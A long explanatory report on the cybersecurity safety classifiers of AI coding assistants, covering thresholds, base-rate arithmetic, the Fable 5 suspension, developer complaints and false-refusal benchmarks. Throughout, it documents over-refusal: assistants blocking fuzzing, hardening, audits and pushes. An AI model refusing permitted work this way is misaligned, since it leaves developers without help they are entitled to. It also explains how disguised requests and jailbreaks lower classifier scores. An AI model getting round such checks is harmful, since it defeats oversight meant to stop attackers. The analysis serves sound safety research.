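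OpenAI rated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna "High" rather than "Critical", and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. This made Sol more appealing to developers who found Astra too restrictive, but that may not last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated "Critical". Since OpenAI matches its safeguards to these ratings, the newer Sol presumably has checks closer to Astra's.

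### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind typically gives each exchange a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which exchanges are blocked. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 100, a request to tidy up documentation gets 2, a fuzz harness 30, a program that reproduces a crash 55, and a working exploit for a web browser 95. A threshold of 80 blocks only the exploit. Lowering it to 50 also blocks the crash program, and lowering it to 25 also blocks the harness.

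Attackers disguise their requests. Somebody who presents the browser exploit as a debugging exercise might lower its score to 65, which a threshold of 80 would miss and a threshold of 50 would catch. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 creates the safety margin.

Anthropic also justifies the margin by pointing to jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock something that was probably harmless anyway, while the dangerous behaviour stays blocked. In the invented scores, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 20 points would get the fuzz harness under a threshold of 25, but the browser exploit would still score 75.

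The margin affects some programmers more than others. People who build shopping carts or draw charts rarely write anything that scores near the threshold. The requests just below the dangerous ones tend to be about crashes, hostile input and memory, which are all part of secure development work. According to Anthropic's description of its Fable 5 classifiers, they also block ambiguous requests, such as those for finding security vulnerabilities. That category already includes a lot of defensive work, and the margin starts below it.

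Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both by scoring the fuzz harness lower and the disguised exploit higher. That may be how Anthropic reduced blocks in Fable 5.2 without, by its own account, weakening the safeguards.

### Base rates

The share of mistaken blocks rises further when attackers are rarer than in the earlier example, which had 10 harmful requests to 1,000 legitimate ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900. It therefore blocks 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 from everybody else:

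```
correct share of blocks = 99 / (99 + 9,999) = about 1%
```

A developer this system blocks is almost certainly innocent, even though the system classifies both innocent and malicious users correctly 99 per cent of the time. For even half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

The table compares this threshold with a looser one, which catches 90 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones. These numbers are also invented.

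| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 99 | 90 |
| Malicious requests missed | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 1% | about 8% |

Going from the loose threshold to the strict one stops nine more malicious requests and blocks about 9,000 more legitimate ones. That is roughly 1,000 mistaken blocks for each additional malicious request stopped, ten times the average under the strict threshold. This is typical, because the last few attackers to be caught are the ones who look most like ordinary developers.

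The arithmetic also helps explain why OpenAI sorts conversations by topic before judging them. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests concern security, including all 100 malicious ones. If only these go to the detailed check, with the same error rates as before, it blocks 99 malicious requests and 199 legitimate ones. A third of the blocks are now correct, and the mistaken ones all affect people doing security work. Assuming the same error rates is generous, though, because legitimate security requests look more like attacks than requests about shopping carts do.

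#### Harms of different sizes

The sum's biggest weakness is that it counts a blocked developer and a missed attacker as one error each, even though a successful attack can shut down a hospital and a mistaken block often delays a developer by just a few minutes.

If each mistaken block costs $10 in developer time, the strict threshold costs about $1,000 for each malicious request it stops, and about $10,000 for each of the nine that the loose threshold would have missed. Many malicious requests would do less damage than that, because the attacker is incompetent or the target is worthless. But the attacks that worry OpenAI most include a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at financial institutions with multibillion-dollar consequences. If one malicious request in 100,000 were decisive in causing a billion-dollar loss, the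 average malicious request would do $10,000 of damage, and the strict threshold would roughly break even.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in a thousand, one in 100,000 or one in a hundred million. People who agree on the false positive rate can still disagree about where to set the threshold, because they have different views about very rare events.

Other omissions change the answer in different directions. Strictness is less valuable because blocking a request may not stop an attack, since the attacker can rephrase the request or try another company's model. A fallback makes strictness less harmful, because the developer often still gets a usable answer from the weaker model. But if the blocked request would have fixed a security flaw, the loss is more than ten dollars' worth of time, and it may fall on the software's users rather than the developer.

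### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic publicly changed the threshold for its safeguards in the summer of 2026. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". They were stricter than Anthropic considered ideal, though it reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It planned to reduce false positives after launch.

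Its main reason was that the model's hacking skills would be valuable to criminals, who would work hard to get round the safeguards. The company also thought it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attack before it spread. To help with detection, it began keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it said would also help it find false positives.

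Before the launch, an outside bug bounty paid people to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. It ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

Users objected almost immediately that the safeguards blocked too much. Matt Suiche complained around this time that Fable 5 treated secure coding as a cyber risk. Then, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It thought the safeguards might be too weak because researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

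Anthropic complied but objected strongly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier company could release a new model. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also cited the many users who found the safeguards too broad as a sign that the safeguards were strong. That is weak evidence, because a filter can block many harmless requests and still miss a well-disguised attack.

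By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government first approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

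Anthropic said the new classifier that came with it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also produced the extra false positives in routine coding. Although Anthropic trained a new classifier instead of lowering the threshold on an existing one, the effect on developers was the same.

Anthropic thought the change averted little danger. Its tests had shown that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. By that account, developers got more mistaken blocks and very little extra protection against attacks. But they also got access to Fable 5, and most of them were surely better off with it than without it, even with more interruptions.

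The government's position is harder to assess because it published so little of its reasoning. There is a reasonable case for treating even a harmless bypass as a warning, because it shows that somebody can fool the filter, and the next person may build on the method to do something worse. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, since it quickly fixed the weakness and set up a programme for researchers to report others. But it also wanted to distinguish serious bypasses from minor ones, and drafted a grading scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scheme would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The June bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on added capability.

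The episode gave AI companies a strong commercial reason to be strict. One reported bypass led to every customer losing access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, while thousands of mistaken blocks led to complaints and perhaps some cancelled subscriptions. Competition gives companies a reason to be less strict, because developers who are blocked too often can switch to a rival's assistant. Anthropic substantially reduced cybersecurity interventions in Fable 5.1, two months after Fable 5 returned.

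## Which secure development tasks get blocked

Outsiders learn which tasks trigger the filters mostly from complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a public tracker on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users of Claude Code and Codex report problems in numbered posts called issues. Other users complain on forums or social media, and a few journalists and bloggers have collected cases. The complaints cover some kinds of secure development work fairly well and others hardly at all.

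A legitimate request can set off a filter for three main reasons. The task may overlap with attack work, as when a developer wants to prove that an attacker could use a flaw. The request may share only words with attack work, as when it mentions tokens, which attackers steal but which are also the strings ordinary websites use to remember that a visitor has logged in. Or the filter may react to unrelated text that the model read, such as a server log full of hostile requests.

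A better filter could stop blocking requests over a harmless word without helping any attacker, but blocks on work that helps both defenders and attackers are much harder to remove.

Users can rarely tell which cause applies. Helton's error message in April mentioned "violative cyber content" without pointing to a passage. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Codex began explaining its safety blocks more clearly in version 0.166.0, on 29 October. Nearly all the complaints below are older, so the causes suggested for them are inferred from what the user was doing.

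### Memory safety

The biggest gap in the record is memory safety. It is hard to find a clear, dated report of an assistant blocking crash triage (sorting crashes by cause and seriousness) or work with sanitizer output. A sanitizer is a tool built into a test version of a program that stops it at a bad memory access and prints what happened.

There is good reason to expect blocks when developers triage sanitizer crashes. A sanitizer report gives the type of error, the memory address, the number of bytes involved, and the function calls that led to the error. Many published exploits start from that information. Triage also requires judging how serious a crash is, which depends largely on whether an attacker could use it to take control of the program.

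The closest documented cases involve work related to secure development, such as writing exploits. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April that Claude Code had started blocking exploit development that had worked a few days before. Tim Becker, who raised the problem on X, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error every time. Many people develop exploits with permission, so the blocks may have stopped legitimate work, but exploit development is roughly what Anthropic built the filter to stop.

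Aident's *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?*, a guide on a vendor's blog, cites a Codex issue in which a scan of the user's own Python code stopped during validation, the step that checks whether a suspected flaw is real. Python manages memory automatically, so the flaw probably wasn't a memory error, but a C developer with a file that crashes their program goes through the same step. OpenAI counts validating findings as ordinary development, so under its own rules the scan should probably have finished.

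Vaughan's April list of common Codex triggers includes debugging container escapes, in which a program breaks out of the isolated environment meant to hold it. Anthropic puts such escapes in its high-risk category for Fable 5. Engineers who maintain the isolation do some of the same work as attackers, since the obvious way to test it is to attempt an escape. The list also includes parsing network protocols, which Vaughan thinks looks like reconnaissance. This task overlaps only slightly with attackers' work, because almost any program that communicates over a network has to parse a protocol.

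The lack of reports about crash triage may mean that blocks are rare. It may also be because developers describe the work as debugging, or because the people who do it all day have verified access and meet fewer filters.

### Fuzzing

The evidence on fuzzing is a single sentence. In August 2026, Vaughan listed writing a fuzz harness among the tasks that had set off Codex's cybersecurity warning, and "fuzz" among the words that trigger it. Vaughan cites two issues in support. Judging by their titles, one concerns routine repository maintenance and the other "benign software development prompts". Either may mention a harness in its text, but neither title mentions fuzzing.

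If the word "fuzzing" alone is enough to trigger a block, the cause is vocabulary shared with attack work. Writing a fuzzing harness overlaps only mildly with that work. Good fuzzers are free and well documented, so an attacker who can't get a harness from Codex loses very little.

### Input validation

No well-documented complaint is about a test that submits an injection string to a login form. The closest is another entry on Vaughan's April list, writing security test suites, which Vaughan says gets blocked because of "exploit-adjacent language". The list also includes code that handles logins, cookies and sessions.

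A second list, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), concentrates on vocabulary. It draws on Codex complaints from the spring and summer, and several of its terms come up constantly when a program checks what arrives from outside:

- "HMAC" is a code attached to a message to prove that the sender holds a shared key and that nobody has altered the message. A shop's website might use one to check that a payment notice really came from its bank.
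- "HTTP 403" is a web server's standard reply when it refuses access. A developer who tests that ordinary customers can't open the administrator's page is hoping to see it.
- "Payload" means the data a message carries, and also the part of a piece of malware that does the damage.

In each of these cases, the request shares words with a request for help with an attack, though the tasks are mostly different. Vaughan goes further, writing that the classifier gives similar scores to fixing a check in one's own system and bypassing it in somebody else's. That would be a serious flaw, but Vaughan cites no measurement of the scores.

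The injection test is different because its attack string is real. A filter that reacts to `' OR '1'='1` has correctly recognised an attack, but the string appears in many tutorials and does nothing to a site that handles input properly. Teaching material has the same problem because lab exercises ask students to carry out small attacks on practice systems. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* says that Claude flagged legitimate lab content, among other things, in April 2026. Anthropic's July list classes education as benign.

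### Attestation and secure boot

Issue 64405 in the Claude Code tracker concerns secure boot work. According to yurukusa's description from early June 2026, the user was flashing firmware to circuit boards and provisioning their eFuses, work that the hardware's maker documents. In yurukusa's explanation, security terms build up over a long session until an instruction as plain as "flash the remaining boards" triggers the filter.

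That fits what Anthropic has since written about its classifiers on Opus 5, which check everything the model reads. It also points to shared vocabulary as the main cause. Sessions about secure boot and discussions of how to defeat it are both full of keys, boot code, signatures and ways of locking a chip. But burning a key fingerprint into one's own boards barely helps an attacker.

A block is worse than most if it interrupts a developer who is partway through writing keys to eFuses on a batch of boards. Writing to an eFuse is permanent, so the developer has to work out which boards already have their keys.

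yurukusa sells a monthly digest about Claude Code's failures, and so has a reason to make them sound serious. Still, the page gives issue numbers that anyone can look up, which is more than can be said for the evidence on fuzzing.

### Hardening and system administration

Hardening means changing a system's settings or code to give intruders fewer ways in. It produces more complaints than any of the four kinds of work above, perhaps because so many people do it.

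Issue 61185 is the clearest example of unrelated text causing a block. A user running routine checks on a system had Claude Code print a 17,000-line blocklist, and yurukusa believes this output alone was enough to trigger the classifier. Blocklists typically name addresses or websites a system should reject, so the user's own defences probably supplied the suspicious text. In issue 63751, a developer was hardening their own software. After the first block, Claude Code kept blocking whatever they typed next.

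In another case, a Firefox user wanted Claude Code to audit a browser profile based on arkenfox, a set of settings that tightens the browser's privacy and security. ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) summarises the user's post of 26 April. Claude Code was blocked when the user ran the project's update script with the option that prints its help text. The user called the blocks "totally random". The help text was harmless, but Claude may already have read a long settings file about certificates, tracking and encryption. Blocks will often look random to users if the trigger is in text they haven't read.

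Helton's question about git hooks, also from April, is less clearly a false alarm than it first appears, because an attacker who can change a developer's hook settings can run programs on that developer's machine. Helton writes about red-team work and asked for "interesting patterns" in the new options. Someone trying either to abuse hooks or to guard against that abuse could have asked the same thing.

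The Codex complaints that Vaughan collected in July are similar, though their titles give less detail. Issue 19738 is about routine system administration. In issue 32468, filed on 11 July, the user complains that Codex repeatedly hid its answers during authorised defensive work on a local repository. The title of issue 32225 calls the Codex app "operationally unusable" for blue-team work, the defence of an organisation's own systems.

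### Dependencies and secrets

Most programs rely on libraries written by other people. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, it usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Every developer who uses the library then has to decide whether the flaw affects them. Vaughan's August article lists this triage among the tasks that Codex has flagged. The evidence is the same two issues as for fuzzing, so it is equally thin.

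To learn whether a flaw matters, the developer has to work out how hostile input could reach it, which is also the first thing an attacker needs to know. Anthropic notes in its July text that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the vulnerability. Even so, Anthropic's benign category would cover most CVE triage if the classifiers followed it exactly, though Vaughan's example comes from OpenAI's product.

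Secrets management is the storage and regular replacement of the passwords and keys that programs use. According to Vaughan, Codex's filter reacts to the terms "secrets", "sync", "PAT" (personal access token) and "GCP Secret Manager", the name of Google's service for storing secrets. If Vaughan is right, a developer moving passwords out of source code and into a proper store could trigger a warning by naming the store. One part of the job does overlap with theft, since an intruder would also search a codebase for exposed passwords in the first few minutes.

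### Smart-contract audits

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money. Its code is often public and hard to change once it is running, so a thief who finds a flaw may be able to empty the contract before its owners can react. Developers therefore audit contracts carefully before launch.

On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, several developers complained that the model wouldn't help with audits. These cases are the best attributed in the record because Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* names and quotes the developers. Joseph Delong, chief executive of Colossus Pay, said that Fable 5 "won't even look at my repo". Banteg, a developer at the crypto project Yearn, complained that the safeguards stopped every security-related prompt.

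Fable 5 passed these requests to Opus 4.8, so the developers could still get an audit, but from a weaker model. That is a serious loss in this kind of work, because an auditor wants to find the flaw that the cleverest thief would find, and a weaker model is more likely to miss it.

Thieves and auditors look for the same flaws in the same public code, and the subtlest of those flaws fall under Anthropic's high-uplift rule. Oddly, Anthropic's July list puts "wallet stealing" outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers.

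Zeng Jiajun, who founded a tool for recovering lost crypto wallets, found Fable 5 too sensitive even for developing an app on Ethereum, one of the main blockchains. Ordinary app development isn't an audit, but it involves private keys, signatures and transfers of money, so shared vocabulary is a more likely cause.

These complaints all date from Fable 5's first day. Anthropic has since released two newer versions with far fewer cybersecurity blocks, so the complaints don't show how Fable 5.2 handles an audit today.

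### Blocks on requests that have nothing to do with security

Some complaints involve no security work. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that Anthropic's usage policy had blocked three trivial requests: changing a setting from true to false, reversing what a test expected, and writing "Hello, world!" The user said the error appeared more and more often when they repeated the same prompt.

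No plausible filter would block "Hello, world!" by itself. The editor may have sent other text from the project along with the request, or the conversation may still have contained a flagged passage. The block could also have been a software fault.

Protos reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 when the biologist Olivia Scharfman said hello. Famulare, who works on disease modelling, had a similar experience. At the time, Fable 5 switched models on most biology requests. If its checks also read notes from earlier conversations, as Anthropic says those on Opus 5 do, a biologist's greeting would have come with notes about biology, which may explain the switch. A security engineer's greeting could trigger a switch in the same way.

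Account flags also make it harder to tell which task caused a block. Vaughan's August article describes Codex flags that carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after users logged out. One of the April complaints came from a user who was only rearranging an interface, but something the user had done days earlier could have triggered the flag.

Some complaints that mention a policy don't concern cybersecurity. In May 2026, a user reported in *Tell HN*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, that Claude had repeatedly failed to produce the text of the AGPL, a common open-source licence. The error came from a separate filter on Claude's output. Rentier Digital, a commentator's site, attributes many of the refusals after Opus 4.7 to an instruction that Claude Code added to the contents of every file it read. If this is correct, the main model was refusing because of Claude Code's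 instruction, and loosening the classifiers wouldn't have prevented those refusals.

### The Codex update that blocked code pushes

After an update in July 2026, Codex reportedly classified ordinary code uploads as data theft. The classifications came from Guardian, a second AI agent that reviews some of Codex's actions before Codex carries them out, rather than from the cybersecurity classifier.

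Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no approval. Guardian can review actions that go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI designed this review to stop Codex from sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for passwords, weakening security or doing irreversible damage.

Version 0.144.0 became the stable release on 9 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). According to Vaughan, the update gave Guardian new instructions, and Guardian then flagged ordinary pushes to private repositories. A push uploads a developer's changes to a shared server, and many developers do it several times a day.

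A push sends private source code from the developer's machine to a remote server, and an intruder could steal the code with the same command. The only difference is who controls the server. If a reviewer has no information showing that the repository belongs to the user, it could reasonably classify the push as sending private data to an untrusted destination.

OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July, in version 0.144.2. In the release note, as Vaughan quotes it, OpenAI blames a "prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions made the reviewer worse. OpenAI doesn't mention pushes in the quoted note. For those, Vaughan cites the release notes of 0.144.0, which is a strange source because OpenAI would normally have written them before users ran into the problem. Vaughan also writes that Guardian classified publishing a package as a supply-chain attack and replacing old passwords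 as stealing them, but gives no source for either claim. The faulty update and the rollback are well supported, while the claim about pushes is plausible but comes from only one commentator.

A software fault blocked the pushes. OpenAI had never decided to forbid them, and it fixed the problem in four days by restoring the previous text. To the developer, and in the complaint on the tracker, the fault would have looked much like a block from a deliberately wide safety margin.

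### How many complaints there are

The best-known count of complaints about usage-policy blocks in the Claude Code tracker comes from The Register. Sources citing its article put the number at two or three a month in mid-2025 (yurukusa) and more than 30 in April 2026 (SC Media), at least a tenfold rise in less than a year.

The April release of Opus 4.7 probably explains part of the rise. A reply in another Cursor forum thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, says the model's filters were noticeably stricter than Opus 4.6's and were producing many false positives on legitimate code. The reply appears to come from Cursor's staff, who would see errors from many customers. It also suggests that the problem wasn't confined to Claude Code.

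Opus 4.7 can't be the whole explanation, because complaints had been climbing since October 2025 and the exploit developers lost their sessions before the model was released. Not all 30 complaints concern cybersecurity. SC Media's examples include computational biology and prompts written in Russian.

Claude Code also had more users by then. If the number of users had grown fivefold over the period (an invented figure), complaints per user would only have doubled or tripled. People were also using it for bigger jobs. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it reported that users were handing over their hardest coding work with less supervision. Longer jobs produce more false alarms even if nobody changes the filter.

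Claude Code had other problems in April. On 26 March, Anthropic had shipped a change meant to save computation, but it caused the assistant to lose its earlier reasoning. On 7 April, the company reversed a separate decision about how much effort Claude Code made by default, after users complained that the product seemed less intelligent. Neither fault would produce a message about the usage policy, but users who are already annoyed and on the tracker are more likely to report the next problem.

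The figures for Codex are even less precise. Vaughan counted at least ten substantial issues about false positives between April and July 2026. The July and August articles together cite twelve different issue numbers, but Vaughan chose them as examples and didn't try to count every case. Issue 23381 dates from 19 May and issue 32468 from 11 July. GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence, so the Codex project gained about 9,000 entries in under eight weeks. Judging by the ones Vaughan found, complaints about the filter were a tiny share of those entries.

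None of these counts can give a false positive rate. If The Register's estimate of Claude's users is right, thirty complaints is one or two per million users, which obviously isn't the share who were wrongly blocked. Most people who get blocked will rephrase the request or give up, and only a few will write a bug report. yurukusa asks those few to add to an existing issue instead of opening a new one, so the number of issues stays low even if many people have the problem. OpenAI's users have some incentive to report blocks, because one of the company's engineers told them on the tracker that their reports help train the classifier.

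The people who do complain are also unusual, because they tend to know about GitHub issues, feel confident that their work is legitimate, and care enough to argue. Some are probably wrong about their own case, and a few may be attackers. Outsiders reading an issue see the user's description of the task but almost never the full conversation.

The trackers also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. People report error messages that interrupt a job, but they mostly don't report a vague answer about a memory bug or a weaker model's answer that misses a flaw. Researchers can find some of these unreported failures by giving models a fixed set of legitimate requests and grading every reply.

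## Refusal rates on fixed sets of prompts

Researchers send several models a set of legitimate requests, classify each reply as an answer or a refusal, and report the share refused. They usually call this share the false refusal rate, and it is the false positive rate for that set of requests. Unlike a bug tracker, this method also records the requests that the models answered.

A model's refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are in the set. Researchers tend to choose borderline ones, because a sample of ordinary programming requests would produce very few refusals. A model that refuses 20 per cent of a benchmark therefore does not necessarily refuse 20 per cent of what developers ask.

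### From CyberSecEval 2 to FORTRESS

In April 2024, researchers at Meta applied the idea to cybersecurity in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). They tested models on harmless prompts that might look malicious to a model, and on requests for help with real attacks. The second set is necessary because a model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero. Several models refused fewer than 15 per cent of the harmless prompts, and many did so while still refusing most of the requests for help with attacks. CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model specialised in programming, refused 70 per cent of the harmless prompts.

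Research on malicious code has mostly measured how often models help attackers, rather than how often they refuse legitimate requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, credits CyberSecEval 2 with formalising the trade-off between these two errors but treats false refusals as out of scope.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts. A model with few safety restrictions generated harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones that still looked risky. Three other models then voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and hate. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical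 rankings).

Researchers still use a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, for example in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). It contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it partly reflect how the prompts were chosen.

Fixed sets also go out of date. By 2024, a good model could answer nearly all of the 250 prompts in XSTest, an older handwritten set. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates new prompts tailored to each model. But because each model gets different prompts, their refusal rates are hard to compare.

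*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on the same subject. One pair concerns a famous 1950 robbery in Boston. The adversarial prompt asks how the thieves would defeat modern security systems, and the harmless one asks only for an account of the event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.8 out of 100 for refusing harmless prompts and 14.1 for giving risky answers to adversarial ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 for refusals and 66.3 for risky answers.

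FORTRESS covers weapons, terrorism and crime but leaves out offensive cyber operations, partly because its creators couldn't separate the dual-use cases. In cybersecurity, a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart would often be the same request from different people.

### Requests from a student competition

Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting requests from people whose purpose they already knew. Their study, published in March 2026, covers 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each prompt has a single reply from one of three models released in 2024.

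| Group of prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
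| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary here means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team", "authorized" or "our network".

The rates are out of date, because newer models have replaced all three models in the study and their makers have changed their safeguards a great deal. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The study's explanations may stay relevant for longer. Campbell and colleagues concluded that attack vocabulary drives refusals whatever the user's intent, and that claiming authorisation makes refusals more likely.

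The comparison between models is weaker than it looks because each prompt seems to have gone to only one model, so Claude may have received harder questions than Llama. The study reports 291 refusals in total, which is 12.2 per cent of the 2,390 prompts. At that rate, sending every prompt to all three models would have produced about 870 refusals.

The set also contains no requests that a model should refuse, so Llama's low rate could reflect good judgement or a lack of caution. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology prompts, deals with this by including fifteen requests that any model should refuse.

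### Errors in counting refusals

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched each reply for set phrases such as "I'm unable to". To check it, three of them labelled 200 replies by hand. The program's labels matched the majority label for 80 per cent of the replies. The program classed 50 per cent of the replies as refusals, while the human labellers classed 35 per cent as refusals.

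Some phrases on the program's list, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are poor signs of a refusal. A helpful reply on how to block potentially malicious traffic would count as one. Phrases like these come up naturally in advice on hardening and malware, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates. The program would also miss a vague answer without a warning, although the study set out to count vague help as refusal.

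Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds because the program over-counted. That doesn't necessarily follow. They say they drew the 200 replies at random, but the program flagged half of those replies and only 12.2 per cent of the full set. A simple random sample would almost never produce such a gap. They probably took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, in which case the published figures fix the whole breakdown:

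| | Human label: refusal | Human label: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 65 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 95 |

At those error rates, the 291 flagged replies in the full set would include about 189 real refusals, and the other 2,099 would include about 105 that the program missed. The total is 294, or 12.3 per cent, which is almost exactly the reported rate because the two kinds of error would have happened to cancel out. The estimate of 105 is scaled up from only five missed refusals, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 17 per cent.

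Errors of this kind make comparisons between groups less accurate even when the total is correct. If the program was equally unreliable on both groups, the refusal rates would be about 23 per cent with attack vocabulary and 12 per cent without it. The models would then have refused prompts with attack vocabulary about twice as often as the others, which is still a large difference but smaller than the reported 2.72 times.

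### Small groups and unmatched prompts

Campbell and colleagues don't state how many prompts contained attack vocabulary, but the published rates imply a number. The overall rate is an average of the rates with and without the vocabulary, weighted by the size of each group:

```
share with attack words = (12.2 - 11.2) / (30.5 - 11.2) = about 5%
5% of 2,390             = about 120 prompts
```

The models refused about 36 of these. That is enough to show a real difference between the groups, though not to measure it precisely.

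The most dramatic result in the study rests on far fewer prompts. When a prompt contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, the refusal rate was 50.0 per cent, against 28.7 per cent for attack vocabulary alone. The same calculation gives the size of the group:

```
share also claiming authorisation = (30.5 - 28.7) / (50.0 - 28.7) = about 8%
8% of 120                         = about 10 prompts
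```

The 50 per cent rate represents five refusals in ten prompts. If the program had misread one reply, the rate would have been 40 or 60 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 81 per cent, which includes the 28.7 per cent that the rate is compared with.

Readers cannot work out the counts for each type of task, because the 43.8 per cent refusal rate for hardening could be 70 refusals out of 160 or 7 out of 16. A keyword search sorted the prompts by type, and a prompt that matched several types went into whichever came first on a fixed list. A request to harden a server after a virus infection would count as malware analysis.

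Campbell and colleagues sorted existing prompts by whether they contained attack words. They call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they didn't match the prompts in pairs, and students who write "payload" or "exploit" are probably asking, on average, for something closer to an attack. One prompt quoted in the study asks for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for a competition try-out, but caution about such a tool might be reasonable however the request was worded.

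A better test would send each request twice, once with the attack words and once without. Campbell and colleagues say in an appendix that they rewrote refused prompts this way, but the instruction they print was to remove only claims of authorisation and preserve the attack words. The study therefore shows that refusals were more common among prompts with attack words, but not how much of the difference the words caused.

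### Keywords and meaning

Campbell and colleagues also asked what kind of information best predicts a refusal. They trained one predictor on keywords (the attack vocabulary and the claims of authorisation) and another on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

They compared the predictors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The keywords scored 0.572, only slightly better than guessing, and the embeddings scored 0.827.

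The study concludes that models refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and that simple keyword matching doesn't explain the refusals. About 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none of the eleven attack words.

That is also the main reason the keywords scored so badly. A word that appears in 5 per cent of prompts can't help to rank the other 95 per cent. On the counts implied above, attack vocabulary alone would have an AUC of about 0.54, even though the models refused prompts containing it almost three times as often. A word can therefore have a low AUC and still have a strong effect on the prompts that contain it.

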